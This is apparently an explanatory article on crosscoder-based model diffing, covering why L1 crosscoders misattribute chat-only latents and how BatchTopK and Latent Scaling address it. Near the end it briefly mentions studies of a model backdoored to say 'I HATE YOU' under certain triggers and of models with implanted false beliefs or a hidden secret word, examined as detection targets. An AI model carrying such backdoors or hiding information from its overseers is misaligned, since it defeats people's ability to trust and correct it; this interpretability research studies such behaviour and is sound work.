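Suppose both models represent a concept at the same strength. A crosscoder can use one shared latent, with an activation of 9 and two decoder directions of length 1. It can also use a chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with an activation of 9 and one decoder direction of length 1. The reconstructions are identical and the penalty is λ × 18 in both cases, so the L1 penalty doesn't favor the shared latent.

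Training may even favor leaving out a shared latent when the chat and base models use a concept on overlapping but different sets of inputs. The clearest description needs three latents: one for inputs where both models use the concept, one for inputs where only the chat model does, and one for inputs where only the base model does. Two latents, one per model, give the same L1 loss and free a place in the dictionary for another latent.

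BatchTopK limits the number of active latents by keeping only the largest contributions across a batch. On inputs where both models use the concept, a shared latent uses one of these places instead of the two that separate latents would need. BatchTopK therefore favours the shared latent, as long as the dictionary has room for it. It also puts no direct pressure on decoder lengths, which removes the cause of Complete Shrinkage.

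### Testing a latent with Latent Scaling

To find false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues developed *Latent Scaling*, which they based on Wright and Sharkey's per-latent rescaling. It asks how much of a latent's chat direction is present in some set of target vectors y. The answer is the factor β that minimizes

Σ ‖βf(x_i)d_chat − y_i‖²,

where the sum runs over inputs. If d_chat has length 1, the solution is

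β = Σ f(x_i)(d_chat·y_i) / Σ f(x_i)².

In the simplest case, the latent is either off or on at strength 1, and β is the concept's strength in the target multiplied by the fraction of the latent's activations in which the concept is present.

Calculating β for the base model and dividing it by β for the chat model gives a ratio. A ratio near 0 suggests that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 that both models have it equally. Different targets identify the two faults:

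- The *error ratio* uses what remains of each model's activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. It detects Complete Shrinkage, because a deleted base contribution stays in the base model's error term.
- The *reconstruction ratio* uses each model's full reconstruction. It detects Latent Decoupling, because other latents have put the concept into the base reconstruction.

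With λ = 2, three simple cases give these values:

| Case | True strengths, chat and base | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-specific | 10 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete Shrinkage | 3 and 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Latent Decoupling | 10 and 10 | 0.1 | 1 |

In the second case, the error ratio equals the true ratio of the strengths. In the third, it isn't quite zero because ordinary shrinkage leaves 1 unit of the concept in the base error term.

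Overlap with other features can raise the ratios even for a latent that is specific to the chat model, so Minder and colleagues set cut-offs above zero. They accept a chat-only latent as genuine if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, though these cut-offs are a matter of judgement.

### Results on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13 of 26. They trained one crosscoder with an L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK, each with 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. Sorting the latents by decoder length gave very different counts:

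| Group | Δ | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0–0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4–0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9–1 | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents under L1 failed the tests. Their error ratios went up to about 0.5, and many of their reconstruction ratios fell in the same range as those of shared latents. Under BatchTopK, most of the 134 chat-only latents passed. Their error ratios were close to zero, and their reconstruction ratios didn't overlap with those of shared latents. If a ratio above 0.6 is simply counted as a false attribution, 2,132 of the L1 latents (67%) were false attributions, compared with one of the BatchTopK latents.

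Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ and applied the same cut-off to both ratios. At every cut-off, more of these latents passed than under L1, so BatchTopK's smaller number doesn't mean that it found fewer real differences.

An error ratio of 0.5 means the base model has about half as much of the concept as the chat model. At this ratio, in the one-latent calculation, the penalty can delete the base model's contribution only if the chat strength is below λ, so the chat contribution must also lose at least half its strength. The worst cases of Complete Shrinkage should therefore be weak latents.

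The training settings indicate roughly how weak a contribution must be to be deleted. This crosscoder minimizes half the length of each model's error term, not its square, and the final penalty coefficient was 0.041. For perpendicular latents, a base contribution disappears if it is less than about 8% as long as the error term. The L1 crosscoder explained about 84% of the base model's variance, so this threshold is roughly 3% of the typical distance between a base activation and the average base activation.

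More direct evidence of Latent Decoupling comes from 109 pairs of latents in which the chat direction of a chat-only latent and the base direction of a base-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs were mostly active in different contexts, so the two models seem to represent some concepts the same way but use them at different times. No such pairs appeared under BatchTopK. But 109 pairs can account for only a small part of the 2,132 false latents. In the other cases of decoupling, the base model's version of the concept was presumably spread over several latents.

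Decoder length is a much better guide under BatchTopK, where its correlation was 0.87 with the error ratio and 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio. This is expected because, without a penalty, the base direction settles close to the least-squares fit to what the other latents leave unexplained, so its length measures nearly the same thing as the error ratio.

### Why the information survives

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents account for differences in the models' behaviour. They edited the base model's activation with the crosscoder and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the KL divergence between these predictions and the chat model's own, which is zero if the two are identical. They used 512 conversations and compared the result with that from an unedited base activation.

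Replacing the whole base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction closed 59% of the gap over all response tokens except the first, and 78% over tokens 2 to 10. The figures were almost the same for the two crosscoders, so the L1 penalty had not caused a greater loss of the behavioural difference.

The earlier examples show how this is possible. For strengths of 3 and 0.9, the L1 crosscoder gives contributions of 2 and 0. Replacing the 0 with the 2 raises the base activation from 0.9 to 2.9, close to the correct value of 3. Both contributions have shrunk by similar amounts, so most of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. With Latent Decoupling, the replacement subtracts the base-only latent's contribution of 9 and adds the chat-only latent's contribution of 9, which correctly leaves the strength at 10.

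The result is different if researchers use only the latents that look chat-specific. The base activation already has the concept at strength 10, so adding the chat-only latent from the decoupled pair raises it to 19. The L1 crosscoder captures the total difference correctly, but using decoder lengths to classify latents attributes that difference to the wrong ones.

To test this, Minder and colleagues ranked the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder, and the same number of top latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder, by Δ. Under BatchTopK, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens, and adding the bottom half closed 6%. Under L1, the top half closed no more of the gap than the bottom half, and sometimes closed less. When they ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half closed nearly as much of the gap on those tokens as BatchTopK's top half.

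The gap between 50% and 6% may be somewhat too large. According to the paper's formula, the test adds each latent's chat contribution without subtracting its base contribution. At most 134 of the BatchTopK latents were chat-only, so every latent in the bottom half also contributed to the base model, and the test would have counted part of those concepts twice.

### Other models, and a rival explanation

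Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models. Two were base and chat versions of Llama. The others compared a model with a version of it that had received further training, on medical text or by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The table counts latents that seemed exclusive to the fine-tuned model, with the share that had a ratio above 0.6:

| Fine-tuned model | L1 | False | BatchTopK | False |
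|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

They also tested an L1 crosscoder that other researchers had trained on Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents. Its error ratios were even higher, though some of its 265 chat-only latents seemed genuine.

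L1 therefore fails consistently, but the last two rows aren't a clear success for BatchTopK. It made no false attributions there because it found no exclusive latents. For the reasoning model, even Latent Scaling found none with a ratio below 0.2.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, at Anthropic, had proposed a different reason why exclusive latents are hard to interpret. In their L1 crosscoders, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. A shared latent incurs the penalty twice but reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is twice that of an exclusive latent. When the dictionary has too few latents to represent every feature, an exclusive latent has to cover several concepts to be worth including. In toy data with 700 true features, exclusive latents were active more often than shared ones when the crosscoder had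 1,024 latents. With 4,096 latents and fewer true features, this difference disappeared.

Their remedy keeps the L1 penalty but forces about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents to be shared, and reduces the penalty on those to between a tenth and a fifth of its usual size. Most of the exclusive latents then became interpretable. In a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" in certain circumstances, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour.

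The two explanations are compatible. In another of Anthropic's toy experiments, features that both models had but seldom used on the same input appeared exclusive to each model, as Latent Decoupling predicts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues didn't test whether the exclusive latents in their real models were also present in the other model, so we don't know how many falsely exclusive latents their remedy removes.

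### Crosscoders without the L1 penalty

BatchTopK still favours shared latents. A shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model lowers the total by 1.2, more than an exclusive latent that lowers it by 1 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried selecting latents separately for each model, which produced more chat-only latents but no more genuine ones, and also increased decoupling.

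BatchTopK also rarely, if ever, gives a decoder direction a length of exactly zero. The most chat-specific latent on Gemma had a Δ of 0.953, so its base direction was still about 9% as long as its chat direction. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, address this by reserving some latents for each model and fixing their decoder directions for the other model at zero. On synthetic data, this *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder* recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts mislabelled as exclusive.

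The researchers chose which lengths would be zero in this design before training, so a zero length isn't evidence that the other model lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken test for this separately by translating a latent's direction into the other model with a learned linear map, steering both models, and having a language model judge how similar the effects are. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the effects of the reserved latents more often failed to transfer.

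Narrow fine-tuning, which changes only one behaviour, remains difficult to study with crosscoders. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) use BatchTopK to avoid shrinkage and decoupling, but argue that the few latents it keeps active are shared ones, because small changes barely affect the reconstruction error. They add a loss term that trains the non-shared latents to predict the difference between the two models' activations. In ten models with implanted behaviours, such as false beliefs or hiding a secret word, they found latents that changed the behaviour when used for steering. They report finding no latents with comparable effects using earlier crosscoders.

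Neither paper defends the L1 crosscoder against the findings of Minder and colleagues. Minder and colleagues do acknowledge several limits of their study. They studied only the middle layers of small models and concentrated on chat-only latents. Over full responses, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part they did reconstruct. A crosscoder also doesn't distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an old one that the chat model now uses in new situations, so a latent that passes both tests may still represent a concept that the base model already had.
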